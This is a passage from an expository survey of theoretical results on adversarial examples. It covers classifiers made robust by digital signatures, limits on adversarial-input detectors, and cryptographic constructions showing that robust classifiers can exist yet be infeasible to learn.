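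The failure of known attacks is weak evidence that a network belongs to such a hard family. Bubeck and colleagues recall that researchers trained networks to withstand attacks that take a single gradient step, and others then broke them with several steps. Random weights do not make adversarial examples with small changes hard to find, at least in the networks covered by these theorems, because those networks compute nearly linear functions. Random weights can make collisions hard to find, even for a single random matrix. Is there a natural distribution over whole networks, similar to those people build and train, for which adversarial examples are hard to find on average?

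## Signed inputs: a classifier only an unbounded attacker can fool

Garg and colleagues proved that a gap between the two kinds of attacker is possible. They attached a digital signature to every input of an ordinary classifier. An unbounded attacker can find small changes to the inputs that fool the resulting classifier, but an efficient attacker cannot. Nobody has found a distribution with this gap for the networks people train on photographs or speech.

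### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands for the honest users of a system. In the version for classifiers, inputs are strings of bits and the attacker has a budget $b$, the largest number of bits it may change. The classifier $h$ outputs either a label or the symbol $\star$, which means that it has detected tampering and declines to answer. A round of the game has three steps:

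1. The challenger draws labeled examples from a distribution $D$ and trains $h$ on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker queries $h$ and draws more examples from $D$, as often as its running time allows, and then outputs an input $x'$.

If $x'$ differs from $x$, the attacker wins when the two differ in at most $b$ bits and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor $\star$. If the attacker returns $x$ unchanged, it wins whenever $h(x) \neq y$, so $\star$ counts as a wrong answer. The rules differ because the defender wants to reject tampered inputs, but rejecting an untouched one is an ordinary mistake. If $\star$ never counted as an error, a classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly secure.

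The adversarial risk of $h$ is the highest probability of winning for any attacker of a given kind. Its computational risk is at most $R$ if every efficient attacker wins with probability at most $R$ plus a negligible amount. Neither risk can be lower than the classifier's ordinary error rate, because an attacker can always return $x$ unchanged and win whenever $h$ misclassifies it.

These definitions make a claim of robustness testable. The challenger runs in polynomial time, so anyone with an attack can demonstrate it by playing the game repeatedly and winning more often than $R$ allows.

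### A fresh key for every input

Suppose the classifier $h$ labels black-and-white pictures of digits, 784 bits each, and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Suppose also that for 90 percent of pictures, changing at most 20 pixels can make $h$ give a wrong label. The aim is to build a new classifier around $h$ that efficient attackers cannot exploit, without improving $h$ itself.

In the simplest construction, the source of the pictures holds a signing key and sends every picture $x$ with a signature $\sigma$. The new classifier checks $\sigma$ with the public key, then outputs $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and $\star$ if it is not. An attacker gains nothing by putting a different valid signature on the same picture, since the output is still $h(x)$. To exploit the weakness of $h$, the attacker has to change the picture and forge a valid signature on the changed version, which an efficient attacker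 cannot do.

Garg and colleagues point out two problems with this design. First, the classifier needs the public key, but in the standard definition of a learning problem the learner receives only labeled examples. Allowing extra information would make the question trivial, because one could hand the learner a finished robust classifier. Second, only the holder of the signing key can generate new examples, so the public cannot sample from the distribution.

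They solve this by generating a new pair of keys for every picture, signing the picture, and attaching the public key $vk$ to the input along with the signature. Anyone can now generate examples, and the classifier reads the key from the input. Each key signs only one message, so a one-time signature scheme is enough, even though such a scheme is secure only if nobody reuses a key.

Unfortunately, this allows a new attack. The attacker can generate a key pair of their own, sign the altered picture with it, and replace the attached public key. To prevent this, the input contains the public key in encoded form, written $[vk]$, using an error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundancy so that a decoder recovers the original string even after someone has flipped a certain fraction of the encoded bits. The complete classifier is

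$$h_n(x, \sigma, [vk]) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } x \text{ under the decoded key,}\\ \star & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the length of the encoded key.

The choice of code determines how many flipped bits the decoder can correct. Suppose a 256-bit public key is encoded in 10,000 bits. Repeating each key bit 39 times would use almost all of that length, but an attacker could change a key bit by flipping 20 of its copies. Better codes spread each key bit over the whole encoded string. Known codes with fast decoders can recover the key after any 1,000 flips.

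### What each attacker can do

Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of $h$, let $\beta$ be the probability that an unbounded attacker fools $h$ by changing at most $b$ bits, and let $\ell$ be the length of a signature. Suppose the code corrects a fraction $\rho$ of errors. The main theorem has two parts:

- An efficient attacker who changes at most $\rho n$ bits wins against $h_n$ with probability at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount.
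- An unbounded attacker who changes at most $b + \ell$ bits wins with probability at least $\beta$.

Suppose an efficient attacker wins with at most $\rho n$ changes. Even if all of these changes are in the encoded key, the decoder recovers the original $vk$. The classifier did not output $\star$, so the attacker's signature must be valid under $vk$. If the picture is unchanged, $h$ was already wrong about it, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. If the picture is different, the attacker has signed a new message without the signing key.

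The reduction uses the attacker to build a forger. The forger receives a public key, draws a random picture, and asks for a signature on it, which the security definition for signatures allows. It then encodes the public key, gives the attacker the complete signed input, and outputs the picture and signature that the attacker returns. Whenever the attacker wins by changing the picture, the forger has a valid forgery. So if forgeries succeed with only negligible probability, the attacker wins this way with only negligible probability.

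An unbounded attacker searches for a picture $x'$ within $b$ bits of $x$ that $h$ mislabels. It then tries the $2^\ell$ possible signatures until it finds one that is valid for $x'$. Such a signature must exist, because the holder of the signing key could have produced it. The attacker does not change the encoded key, so it changes at most $b$ bits of the picture and $\ell$ bits of the signature.

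Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has 256-bit public keys and 512-bit signatures. With signatures of that length, a complete input in the example has $784 + 512 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}296$ bits.

| Bits the attacker may change | Efficient attacker wins | Unbounded attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 532 | 5%, plus a negligible amount | at least 90% |
| 1,000 | 5%, plus a negligible amount | at least 90% |
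| about 4,300 | up to about 90% or more | at least 90% |

The last row shows a budget at which the protection ends. The encodings of two unrelated keys differ in about half of their 10,000 bits. To substitute their own key, an attacker has to change only about 4,000 of these bits, because the decoder corrects the remaining 1,000 to match the new key. A new signature differs from the old one in about 256 bits, and the picture needs up to 20 changes. With this budget, an efficient attacker is limited only by their ability to find weak spots in $h$.

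The gap widens as $n$ grows. The budget with which an efficient attacker still fails grows in proportion to $n$, while $b$ stays fixed and the signature can be much shorter than $n$. But if the signature had only $\log_2 n$ bits, an efficient attacker could try all $n$ candidates. With $(\log_2 n)^2$ bits there are $n^{\log_2 n}$ candidates, which is more than any polynomial. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length is a fixed power of $\log n$. This requires a one-way function that takes exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Ordinary one-way functions would still allow signatures whose length is a small power of $n$, such as $n^{0.1}$, so the gap would be narrower but would remain.

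The attacker in the game has only black-box access to the classifier, but the result also holds with white-box access. The only secrets are the signing keys, which the classifier does not contain, so the forger in the proof can give the attacker the complete description of $h_n$.

### A classifier that must always answer

Some systems cannot decline to answer. A self-driving car approaching a traffic sign, for example, has to act even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore give another construction in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1, but unlike the first, it cannot be wrapped around an arbitrary task.

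Each input consists of an encoded message $[x]$, an encoded public key $[vk]$, and $n$ slots that all contain the same $\ell$-bit string. That string is a valid signature on $x$ if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The two labels are equally likely. The classifier decodes the message and the key and outputs 1 if at least one slot contains a valid signature.

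An attacker who may change at most $\rho n$ bits cannot alter the decoded message or key. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to spoil the signature in every slot, which takes at least $n$ changes. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature, but a polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of forging one, so the computational risk is negligible. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it into one slot with at most $\ell$ changes. This turns every 0 into a 1, so the classifier is wrong half the time.

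The copies make the inputs very long. With $n = 10{,}000$ and 512-bit signatures, an input has $2n + n\ell = 5{,}140{,}000$ bits. The classifier resists 1,000 changes, about 0.02 percent of the input, compared with almost 9 percent for the version that can abstain.

A different classifier for the same task could be robust without relying on cryptographic hardness. Suppose it output 1 only if more than half of the 10,000 slots contained valid signatures. With 1,000 changes, even an unbounded attacker could alter at most 1,000 slots, which is too few to change the majority. The gap between bounded and unbounded attackers therefore comes from the choice of classifier rather than the task. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that showing this gap for one classifier does not rule out a fully robust classifier for the same problem.

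Applying the earlier wrapper to a task for which every efficient learner produces a fragile classifier strengthens the result. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2019) construct tasks of this kind in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. With the wrapper applied, no efficient learner can find a classifier that resists unbounded attackers, but there is one that resists efficient attackers.

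### From a gap back to hard problems

The construction relies on a cryptographic assumption. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the converse theorem described earlier shows that any noticeable gap between the two attackers' success rates yields logical formulas that are hard to solve on average. The theorem's proof has to widen any such gap, for example 5 percent against 45 percent, into one between almost never and almost always succeeding.

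Suppose efficient attackers win the security game with probability at most 0.05 and unbounded attackers with probability at least 0.45. We can play the challenger's part by training a classifier and drawing a test example $(x, y)$, then write the search for a winning attack as a logical formula. At least 45 percent of these formulas have solutions, but an efficient algorithm solves at most about 5 percent of all the formulas.

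The proof next combines many such formulas into one puzzle. For a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the puzzle contains $n/\varepsilon^2 = 625$ formulas, and solving it requires solutions to at least a quarter of them, or 157. On average, about 281 of the formulas have solutions, and the probability that fewer than 157 do is at most $e^{-25}$. An efficient algorithm solves only about 31 on average.

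Suppose an efficient algorithm solves the combined puzzle with probability $p$. Given a single new formula, we can hide it at a random position among 624 others that we generate ourselves. The new formula is indistinguishable to the algorithm from the rest, so when the algorithm solves a quarter of them, it solves the new one with probability at least one quarter. It therefore solves single formulas with probability at least $p/4$. This can't exceed 0.05, so $p$ is at most 0.2.

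Finally, the construction requires solutions to many independent puzzles at once. With overwhelming probability, all of the puzzles still have solutions, but by a standard hardness amplification result, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of solving them all.

The argument requires examples that anyone can generate efficiently, which the design with a single secret signing key did not provide. The argument also doesn't recover everything the signature construction assumed. With a one-way function, anyone can generate a hard puzzle together with its solution by picking a random input and computing the output. The formulas here have solutions, but whoever generates the formulas doesn't know them. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap in robustness also implies one-way functions.

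### What the signature protects

All the protection comes from the signature. The inner classifier $h$ is as fragile as before, and anyone who strips off the signature can fool it by changing 20 pixels. Natural images carry no signatures. A camera could sign its pictures, which would expose later tampering, but it would also sign a picture of a road sign with a misleading sticker on it.

The budget in the example also has little to do with what people can see. The attacker may change 1,000 bits and the picture has only 784, so the attacker could replace a 3 with a different digit. The classifier would reject this too, because the signature would no longer match. It checks whether the picture is the one somebody signed, which is different from recognizing what the picture shows.

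Using a fresh key for every input further weakens the scheme's practical value. If a website lets users upload pictures, an attacker can make an adversarial picture, generate a new key pair, sign the picture, and upload it with the public key. The classifier will accept it. This would not count as a win in the security game, where the attacker has to stay within $\rho n$ bits of an input that the challenger chose. A single long-term key would stop the upload, but that design did not fit the definition of a learning problem.

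A sender who can attach 10,000 extra bits also has a simpler defense. The sender could use them for an error-corrected copy of the picture, which the classifier would decode before applying $h$. Known codes can protect all 784 bits against any 1,000 flips, so this would defeat even unbounded attackers with the same budget, without any cryptographic assumption.

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is artificial and reply that their result is an existence proof. Before it, no one had proved that limits on the attacker's computing power could help a classifier. They also hope the idea will extend to more natural tasks, because there are exponentially many ways to tamper with a long input.

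The existence claim is sound, but the number of possible changes is weak evidence for the wider hope. When the coordinates of an input are independent, the polynomial-time attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody succeeds even though there are just as many possible changes. The attack does not apply to signed inputs because the signature and the encoded key make the bits depend on one another in a way that an efficient algorithm cannot reproduce. Nobody has shown that the dependence between the pixels of a photograph has a similar effect.

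### Abstaining without a signature

The first signed classifier relies on being able to decline to answer. Many proposed defenses do the same without cryptography, by trying to detect and reject adversarial inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting these inputs is not much easier than labeling them correctly if one ignores computing time.

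Suppose a detector labels an input correctly and, for every change of size up to $\varepsilon$, either rejects the changed input or still labels it correctly. One can turn it into a classifier that never abstains and resists changes up to $\varepsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an input, the new classifier searches within distance $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input. The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original input, which is within that distance. Any input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

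The search may take exponential time, so this is an impractical way to build a classifier, but it provides a check on claims about detectors. One detector for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, was claimed to have 75 percent accuracy under attacks of size 2.9. This would imply a slow classifier with 75 percent accuracy under attacks of size 1.45. The best known classifier reached only 30 percent at that size. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Researchers, including Tramèr, had already broken many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

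This limit does not apply to the signed classifier, because its rejections are reliable only against efficient attackers. The conversion searches exhaustively for a nearby accepted input, and with the signed classifier that search could find a forgery instead of the original. Tramèr notes that the theorem does not cover robustness that depends on limited computing power.

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) uses abstention on ordinary images. A server secretly splits the classes at random into two groups, trains a network to tell the groups apart, and repeats this many times with new random splits. Each class gets a codeword that lists its group in each split. To classify an image, the server compares the networks' answers with the codewords. It outputs the class with the closest codeword, or abstains if the match isn't good enough.

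With 1,000 networks, the codewords of two classes differ in about 500 places. If the server tolerates fewer than 50 mismatches, an attacker who wants a cat image classified as a truck has to flip the answers of more than 400 networks without knowing what groups they were trained to separate. The proof assumes that no single change to an image fools nearly all the networks that put the two classes in different groups. If every change fails on at least 30 percent of them, the bound on the attacker's chance of success is $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion.

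This assumption is much less secure than the ones behind digital signatures. In tests on CIFAR-10, it held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable to attacks that aimed for the class "frog". Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs are so distinctive that a network learns to detect them whatever else is in their group. The proof also covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance, although in experiments the defense held up against one standard adaptive attack with ten rounds of queries. Unlike the signed classifier, this one has to stay hidden, because an attacker with white-box access could read off the secret splits. The defense relies on the attacker's lack of information, so the proof limits the number of queries but does not need to limit the attacker's computing time.

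### Attackers with somewhat more computing power

The comparison so far has been between polynomial time and no time limit. Real attackers and defenders have limited resources, and one may have more than the other. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study this case in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They measure computing power by the number of logic gates in a circuit, which is roughly its running time. Their attacker may submit any input, not just a small change to a given one, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious.

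They prove that when one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every classification task that is easy enough to learn has a transferable attack, a defense, or both. A transferable attack is a single procedure whose inputs fool every smaller defender and look natural to all of them. A defense is a published model for which every smaller attacker either mostly fails to cause errors or produces inputs that get flagged at an unusual rate. The theorem loses a logarithmic factor, so leaving constant factors aside, a side with a trillion gates is covered against opponents with roughly 20,000 gates, not a million. An earlier theorem in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) had a third possibility, a watermark that lets a model's creator prove ownership.

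The proof treats the contest as a game in which one player picks a small attacker and the other a small defender. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one side has a randomized strategy that does well against every opponent. That strategy might mix an enormous number of circuits, but for circuits with $s$ gates, a random sample of about $s \log s$ of them works nearly as well. The square arises because a single circuit containing the whole sample has about $s^2$ gates, up to logarithmic factors.

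The theorem's guarantees are modest. For a task that a learner can solve with 1 percent error, there is either an attack that makes every small defender err at least 10 percent of the time, or a defense that keeps errors below 25 percent unless the flagging rate changes by at least 0.00005. Detecting such a small change could take hundreds of millions of inputs.

Signatures kept an efficient attacker from producing acceptable inputs, but cryptography can also help the attacker. In one of their examples, each natural input consists of a public key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can read it from the unencrypted copy. The attacker submits an encryption of one random bit next to another random bit. Without the private key, no efficient defender can guess the correct label more than negligibly better than chance, or tell that the two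 bits might not match.

For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, the theorem can fail when the advantage is somewhat less than a square. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which each question contains the state of a long calculation after $\ell$ steps and a proof that those steps are correct. A valid answer must carry the calculation at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further. The steps must be done in order, and parallel computing doesn't speed them up much. Some of the questions are encrypted with a scheme that allows computation on them but hides from the model how far the calculation has gone.

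A model published in advance can contain only results its creator had time to compute. An attacker can start with an easy question and keep feeding the model's answers back as new questions until it fails, then encrypt the question it could not answer. If training took $S$ steps, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{S}$ rounds. A defender who can compute after seeing the question can continue the calculation from where the question stops, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$ further steps. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, the task therefore has a defense that does extra work on each input, but neither a transferable attack nor a defense that consists of a fixed model. It is unknown whether a classification task can lack both when the advantage is less than quadratic.

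## Tasks whose robust classifier exists but cannot be learned

In some constructions, the learner faces the hard problem, rather than the attacker as with signed inputs. An attack on these tasks is trivial, often just erasing one bit. A classifier that withstands it exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn that classifier from examples. People often confuse these results with those for signed inputs because both derive claims about adversarial examples from cryptography. Unlimited computing time would let an attacker forge the signatures on signed inputs, whereas in the tasks below it would let the defender find the robust classifier. The signature wrapper of Garg and colleagues combines the two kinds of construction, turning a task like those below into one with a classifier that efficient attackers cannot fool.

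Here, a classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if, for at least 99 percent of the examples in each class, it gives the right label to every input within $\varepsilon$ of that example.

### Four explanations for fragile classifiers

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why every known classifier was vulnerable. At the time, the best defense for CIFAR-10 labeled fewer than half of the images correctly when an attacker could shift each pixel by about a hundredth of its range. Ordinary classifiers got more than 95 percent of unaltered images right. The paper lists four mutually exclusive explanations:

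1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough, but the computation takes too long.
4. An efficient method exists and nobody has found it yet.

People recognize slightly altered images without trouble, which is evidence against the first explanation. The paper argues against the second by proving that robust learning needs little data if computing time is unlimited. Suppose the learner has a list of $2^{1000}$ candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust. If an attacker can fool a candidate on more than 1 percent of some class, the probability that it withstands attack on all $n$ random examples from that class is at most $0.99^n$. With about 69,000 examples per class, the probability that even one such candidate passes this test is below one third. The number of examples needed grows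 only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but checking the candidates one by one would take exponential time.

Recent work has further weakened the second explanation, that robust learning needs too much data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, measure a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. They prove that in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make. Their learner trains robust classifiers on many random halves of the data and takes a majority vote. Robust learning can still need more data for particular distributions, and the theorem does not count how long each round of robust training takes. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging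 Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently reached the same bound for data that some classifier in the family fits robustly. Montasser also proved that a learner that uses robust training as a black box must sometimes call it a number of times exponential in the VC dimension, so computation may still be an obstacle.

### A hidden subspace that averages do not reveal

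To show that the third explanation is possible, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that is hard in the statistical query model. A learner in this model chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$, but never sees individual examples. Averaging about $1/\tau^2$ examples gives the same information, so an answer accurate to 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. Most standard learning methods, including gradient descent, fit this model because they work by estimating averages.

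The task relies on pairs of distributions that have no values in common, even though the averages of their first few powers are the same. Let $A$ take the values $-1$ and $1$ with probability one half each. Let $B$ take the value 0 with probability two thirds, and $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ with probability one sixth each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like the standard bell curve. Every value of $A$ is at least $\sqrt3 - 1 \approx 0.73$ away from every value of $B$, so a single draw is enough to tell them apart. The paper extends this to pairs whose first $m$ powers have the same averages as the bell curve's and whose values stay about $1/\sqrt m$ apart, then blurs them slightly to make them smooth.

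Each input is a point in $d$ dimensions. Along $k$ secret directions, its coordinates follow distribution $A$ in one class and $B$ in the other. In all remaining directions, both classes follow the bell curve. Anyone who knows the secret directions can determine the class, and the small gaps along them add up to a distance of about $\sqrt{k/m}$ between the classes. Without that knowledge, a learner has to guess, because both classes look like the bell curve in almost any other direction, so a query about the wrong directions reveals almost nothing.

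So far even ordinary classification is hard. To make it easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that is 0 for the first class and a small number $\rho$ for the second. A linear classifier can then classify every example correctly, but an attacker who can move an input by more than $\rho$ can erase this difference. Learning a classifier that is robust to this attack takes a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to $d$ would be enough.

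This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only learners that use only averages over the data. The paper conjectures that the task is hard for every efficient algorithm but does not prove it. The robust classifier also tolerates only small changes. Even at the limit of the method, the tolerated distance grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log d}$, while a typical input has length $\sqrt d$. For a million dimensions, ignoring constants, these two quantities are about 4 and 1,000.

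### Random strings and generated strings

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) gave a much simpler construction that addresses both weaknesses. A pseudorandom generator efficiently stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. If the generator turns 500 random bits into 1,000, the first class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the second consists of the generator's outputs.

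A robust classifier exists because the generator can output at most $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings. Fewer than $2^{470}$ strings lie within 100 bit flips of any given output, so fewer than $2^{970}$ lie that close to any output at all. The chance that a random string is one of these is less than one in a billion. The classifier answers "generated" if its input is within 50 flips of some output, and "random" otherwise. If an attacker flips up to 50 bits of a generated string, the answer is still "generated". The same number of flips can change the answer for a random string only if that string was already within 100 flips of an output, which almost never happens.

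The tolerated change is within a constant factor of the largest possible. In Euclidean distance, the same count allows changes of length 5, while two 1,000-bit strings are at most $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ apart. Both numbers grow as $\sqrt n$ with string length $n$.

This classifier has to search through all the outputs, and no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing, since one that did would distinguish generated strings from random ones. The task therefore fits none of the four explanations, because a robust classifier exists and can be written down, but nobody can run it in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues built a task that fits the third explanation, where the only obstacle is learning, by using a generator with a secret key that makes its outputs recognizable.

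They chose the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which starts from a random square and repeatedly squares it, each time keeping the remainder after division by $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. For example, with $N = 7 \cdot 11 = 77$ and a start at 4, the sequence is 4, 16, 25, 9. The output contains a bit for each number except the last, 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even (here 0, 0, 1), followed by an encoding of the last number. Anyone who knows $N$ can run the generator.

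Someone who also knows the factors can run it backward. The number 9 has four square roots modulo 77, namely 3, 25, 52 and 74, but only 25 is itself a square modulo 77. With the factors, they can easily find this root, check that it is odd, as recorded, and continue back to 16 and 4. A random string would have only a tiny probability of passing all these checks. To anyone without the factors, the outputs look random under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell squares modulo $N$ from certain non-squares.

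An efficient learner that could turn labeled examples of this task into a classifier that is right noticeably more than half the time would break the generator. Given $N$ and a string of unknown origin, we could run the generator to produce training examples, run the learner on them, and apply the resulting classifier to the string. This would distinguish generated strings from random ones without knowing the factors of $N$.

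As before, appending the label to each input as an extra bit makes ordinary learning trivial. An attacker can set this bit to 0 in every input, changing at most one bit per input, and the learner then faces the original problem.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, points out a gap in the argument. The classifier that tolerates large changes is slow, and the efficient one needs the last number in the sequence intact, because a single wrong bit there ruins the backward computation. The efficient classifier can try every possible correction, but the number of candidates grows from about 500,000 for two flips in 1,000 bits to about $10^{85}$ for 50 flips. With the factors alone, the known efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a constant number of flips, however long the string is. Whether one can do better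 is related to an old open problem in number theory. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges the gap and adopts the repair Degwekar and colleagues suggested, encoding each string with an error-correcting code. The holder of the factors can then undo the flips before running the generator backward.

### Weaker assumptions and larger changes

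Degwekar and colleagues also used error-correcting codes to build three new kinds of task, each with its own assumption.

In the first, no efficient robust classifier exists at all. Take a function $g$ from $n$ bits to one bit that no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably better than by guessing. Examples of the two classes are

$$(0,\ \text{Encode}(x, g(x))) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1,\ \text{Encode}(x, 1 - g(x)))$$

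for random $x$. The first bit gives the label away. Once an attacker has erased it, a classifier can decode $x$ and the bit next to it, but has to compute $g(x)$ to know which class they came from. An unbounded classifier can do this, even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of the encoded bits.

This result needs no cryptographic assumption. Functions like $g$ exist because there are far more functions on $n$ bits than short programs. The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, since values of $g$ need not be quick to check. However, the source of the examples has to compute $g$ too. The source can avoid this by using a one-way function $f$ that never maps two inputs to the same output. It picks a random $z$ and publishes $f(z)$ with one bit that is easy to compute from $z$ but hard to guess from $f(z)$.

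The second task has an efficient robust classifier that nobody can learn efficiently. It replaces $g$ with a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which is easy to compute with the key $k$ and looks like a random function without it. Such functions exist if one-way functions do, so the task needs no further assumption. The key holder decodes the input, computes $F_k(x)$ and compares. If the encoded part has 8,000 bits, this still works after any 1,000 bit flips. A learner sees many values of $F_k$, but they don't help predict the value at a new $x$.

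One could object that the second task is hard for a reason that has little to do with robustness. The data contain an unlearnable function, and the first bit merely hides this. A learner cannot even generate new examples. The third task avoids this objection by using learning parity with noise, which is like learning with errors except that all arithmetic is modulo 2, so an error flips a bit.

The first class in this task consists of the codewords of a secret linear code, which are all the strings that satisfy a set of equations modulo 2. The second class consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can recover the equations by Gaussian elimination, then classify unaltered inputs and generate any number of new ones. But elimination fails once an attacker flips a few random bits. If the assumption holds, no efficient learner can then do noticeably better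 than chance.

The secret is a set of unusually short equations for the same code. For inputs of 8 million bits, there are a million checks, each adding up 331 bits. A codeword passes every check, and a codeword with every bit flipped fails every check because 331 is odd. Each bit appears in at most 331 checks, so an attacker who flips 1,000 bits changes the results of at most 331,000 checks, and a majority vote still gives the right label. Because this task relies on the attacker's changes to make learning hard, its classifier tolerates only about one flip in 8,000 bits, far less than in the second task, and the number of flips it tolerates grows as the square root of the input length.

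All of these attacks are efficient by design. Degwekar and colleagues call a task hard only if a single efficient attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. They considered it unsatisfactory to require only that every learned classifier have adversarial examples nearby. They argue that the existence of these examples would not matter if nobody could find them.

### Either robust learning works or cryptography follows

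With this strict definition, we can also prove a theorem in the opposite direction. Suppose that we can generate a task's examples efficiently, that some classifier is right on at least 90 percent of each class whatever the attacker does, and that an efficient attacker $P$ limits every efficiently learned classifier to 60 percent. Then one-way functions exist.

The proof uses the two distributions of inputs that $P$ produces, one from each class. The robust classifier tells them apart, so they barely overlap, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart well, because such an algorithm would be a successful learner. By a standard theorem, two such distributions yield a one-way function. In outline, the function takes a class label and a string of random choices, uses them to generate an example and alter it with $P$, and outputs the result. Recovering the function's inputs from its output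 would reveal which class the example came from.

Degwekar and colleagues describe this as a win-win result because, for every such task, either we can learn a robust classifier efficiently or we gain a new basis for encryption. Some tasks would yield a form of public-key encryption. To send a bit, the sender generates an example of the corresponding class and alters it with $P$, and the receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier. This works only if anyone can generate new examples and the receiver can create the task together with its robust classifier. Tasks that come from nature fail the second condition because they don't come with a known robust classifier.

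The theorem requires a single attacker that works against all classifiers, whereas real attackers usually tailor their changes to a particular model. If a task is hard only because of tailored attacks, it is unknown whether cryptography follows. Degwekar and colleagues can combine tailored attacks into one that defeats every classifier with running time up to $T$, but the combined attack takes longer than $T$ to run, which is too slow to give a one-way function.

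*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* derives limits on ordinary learning from worst-case hardness rather than cryptography. These limits apply to learners that are also restricted to few examples. The win-win theorem does not rule out a similar obstacle to robust learning.

### An attacker whose limits are unknown in advance

All of these tasks fix the attacker's distance measure before training. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) shows that a defender who does not know the measure may need a far larger model. In a simplified version of its task, each input contains three encryptions of its label under three different keys, and the attacker may replace one of them with an encryption of the wrong label. A defender who knows which encryption is at risk needs to store only the key to one of the others, but one who doesn't must store all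 three keys and take a majority vote. The keys are enormous, so they determine the model's size. In the full construction, with about 10,000 encryptions per input, a model of size $10^{10}$ is enough if the defender knows the measure in advance. If the attacker chooses it after training, every efficient robust classifier needs a model at least 250 times as large. Here the robust classifier is easy to find but too big to store. The result is relevant to images, where a slight shift or rotation changes many pixels but hardly affects what people see.

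### Engineered tasks and ordinary data

The two groups drew opposite conclusions about natural data. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of the computational limits of learning. They say the most important open question is whether similar hardness can be proved for natural distributions, and note that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, could be built from a task such as classifying images. They therefore lean toward the fourth explanation, that efficient robust learning is possible wherever a robust classifier exists, but nobody has found the right algorithm.

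The optimistic reading is more convincing for public-key encryption than for one-way functions. Cryptographers know few ways to build public-key encryption, and all of them need special structure. One-way functions need much less, and a natural process that is easy to run and hard to reverse would not be so strange. But the engineered tasks are weak evidence for the pessimistic reading. In each, ordinary learning succeeds through a clue that the attacker can destroy, and the rest of the input is useless without a key. Photographs contain plenty of other information that people use without a key. Still, human vision shows only that an efficient robust classifier exists, not how hard it is to learn one.

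A recent theorem shows that requiring robustness can add little to the running time of learning when the data are simple enough. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a learner for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. The learner is compared with the best classifier for which a random input lies within distance $r$ of the boundary between the classes with probability at most $Kr$, for every $r$. For a flat boundary, $K$ is about 0.8 or less. The learner's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than this classifier's, and the share of inputs within $r$ of its own boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. If $Kr$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, the running time is roughly $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the known lower bound for learning without any robustness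 in the statistical query model.

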